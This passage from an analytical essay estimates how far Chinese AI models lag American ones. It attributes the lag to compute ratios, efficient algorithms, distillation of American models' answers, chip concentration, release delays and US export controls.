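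Most of these predicted lags are longer than the observed ones. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so Kimi was nearly seven months behind, compared with the 14 to 25 months predicted in the middle column. Under the formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a developer with about a quarter of the leaders' effective compute, and a three-month lag to one with more than half.

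Developers also need time to turn chips that arrive in 2026 into models. If g is 10, the rise in the chip ratio from 4.7 to 7.7 would add about two and a half months to the predicted lag, but little of that would show in models released by December 2026.

A ratio between countries may be the wrong one to use, since companies train the models. By one estimate, the whole Chinese AI industry has about as much computing power as OpenAI. If four Chinese companies shared it equally, each would have a quarter of OpenAI's, and the formula would predict a lag of 7.2 months. That is close to the observed average, but the equal split is only an assumption, and a company doesn't use all its chips to train its best model.

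The formula therefore suggests that the compute gap is large enough to explain the whole observed lag, and that Chinese developers have probably made up for part of that gap in other ways.

### What shortens the lag

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of better algorithms making up for less computing power. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, about a month before xAI released Grok 3. The two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index (139.3 and 138.7), although xAI used about 87 times as many operations in training. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers and the version of Grok 3 compared here probably doesn't. OpenAI had introduced that method commercially four months before R1's release, so DeepSeek was partly catching up with an American idea.

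Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, makes a similar claim for GLM-5.4, released in November 2026. The model has 750 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

American developers can copy such improvements and run them on more chips. If g is 10, an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a task cuts a developer's lag by 3.6 months while only that developer has it. Once the leaders adopt it too, the ratio R and the lag return to their earlier values.

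**Learning from American models.** In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and uses them to train a weaker one. Developers everywhere do this, and it isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about distillation (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

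Distillation saves computing power because the American company has already done the computing needed to find each answer. The Chinese developer pays for an expensive query once and can use the answer many times. But it still has to train its own model, and it cannot copy all of the stronger model's abilities this way.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The House committees report that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers. This shows that the developers thought the answers were worth some effort to get, but not how much the answers helped.

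The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Zhipu missed its November 2026 target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. If so, Zhipu had relied heavily on American models' answers. This is one report from anonymous sources about one model, but it fits the view that distillation had been shortening Chinese models' lag.

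**Concentrating scarce chips.** A company with few chips can put a larger share of them into one training run, leaving fewer for everything else. If an American developer uses a tenth of its chips for its main model and a Chinese rival uses a fifth, the effective chip ratio between them halves, which shortens the lag by 3.6 months at a g of 10.

Following is also easier than leading, as scaling01 notes, because the leaders' products show which approaches work. A follower can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments. Since every Chinese developer benefits from this, a shorter lag doesn't imply that any of them could overtake the leaders with the chips they have.

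### What a lag in released models leaves out

Companies don't always release a model as soon as they finish training it. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited about 114 days before releasing the related Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for as long, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro immediately after training, the lag between finished models would be 178 days, almost three times the 64 days between releases. These delays make the lag look shorter than it is, but they don't explain why the measured lag has shrunk, because American companies also held models back in 2023.

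Scores also don't fully predict how useful a model is. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

Having few chips also limits how many users a company can serve. Zhipu had to cap sign-ups for its coding service, and Asia Society describes frequent disruptions at DeepSeek as a sign of overloaded servers. Test scores don't measure this capacity, since a test takes only a few thousand answers. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, but a low price per answer doesn't show how many answers the company can supply.

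Open weights partly get round this limit, because other companies can download a Chinese model and run it on their own chips, including American chips in the United States. Fireworks, an American company that does this for customers, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Chinese models can spread abroad without Chinese chips, though the company that runs a model may earn most of the revenue. Some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, according to the House committees.

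Developers test new ideas in many smaller runs before committing to a large one, so a company short of chips also tries fewer ideas and releases models less often. In the latest era that Cloutier and colleagues describe, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average, while Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. The comparison is uneven because the first figure covers all models from two companies and the second covers only major models from one.

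### Whether chips still limit Chinese developers

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a February commentary, argues that the case for strict controls depended on AI improving rapidly towards systems that surpass humans at every mental task. It says progress has plateaued, so denying China the best chips reduces American suppliers' sales without securing a decisive advantage. It cites Zhipu's GLM-5 as evidence that China can manage without those chips, saying the model matches American models at coding and relies entirely on Chinese chips.

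Later evidence contradicts the plateau. On the index that Raschka uses, the best public model passed 323 in June 2026, 337 in September and 368 by December. Epoch AI's index also shows faster growth since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024 than for models without reasoning. If progress continues at this pace, a delay of months is more useful to Washington than commentators assumed.

GLM-5 remains the best example of a capable model built on Chinese hardware, but Zhipu may not have enough of that hardware. According to the Business Times, the November 2026 rule on American chips in foreign data centres could delay the larger GLM-5.5 until 2027. That delay would be unlikely if Zhipu could rely on Chinese chips alone.

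Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms can replace raw computing power, and countries gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from having the best model. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points to DeepSeek as a company that built a strong model anyway.

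Better algorithms do mean that a fixed amount of computing power produces a better model each year. This is a weaker argument about competition with American companies, because they benefit from the same improvements. The argument about spreading AI is partly an argument that chips matter. Small models can run on phones without a data centre, but popular online services need many chips to answer their users, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have struggled to provide such services.

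Chinese developers say a shortage of chips limits them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Asia Society's article reports that Chinese AI executives call computing power the only bottleneck to competing globally. Companies have a motive to say this, since blaming a chip shortage can excuse a weaker product or support a request for subsidies. But the same companies pay high prices for smuggled chips and rent others abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough.

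Losing all access to overseas computing power could lengthen the interval between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more, people familiar with the company told the Business Times. If the interval depends mainly on the number of chips, that implies about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad.

The new rule and the blocks on distillation reached Chinese developers at almost the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would not alone show which of them caused it. GLM-5.5 was already late a week after the rule took effect, so the blocks are the likelier cause of that first delay. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek as another company whose flagship model has stalled. Researchers could better separate the two causes by comparing companies that rent many chips abroad with companies that rent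 few, since American companies' safeguards apply to both groups.
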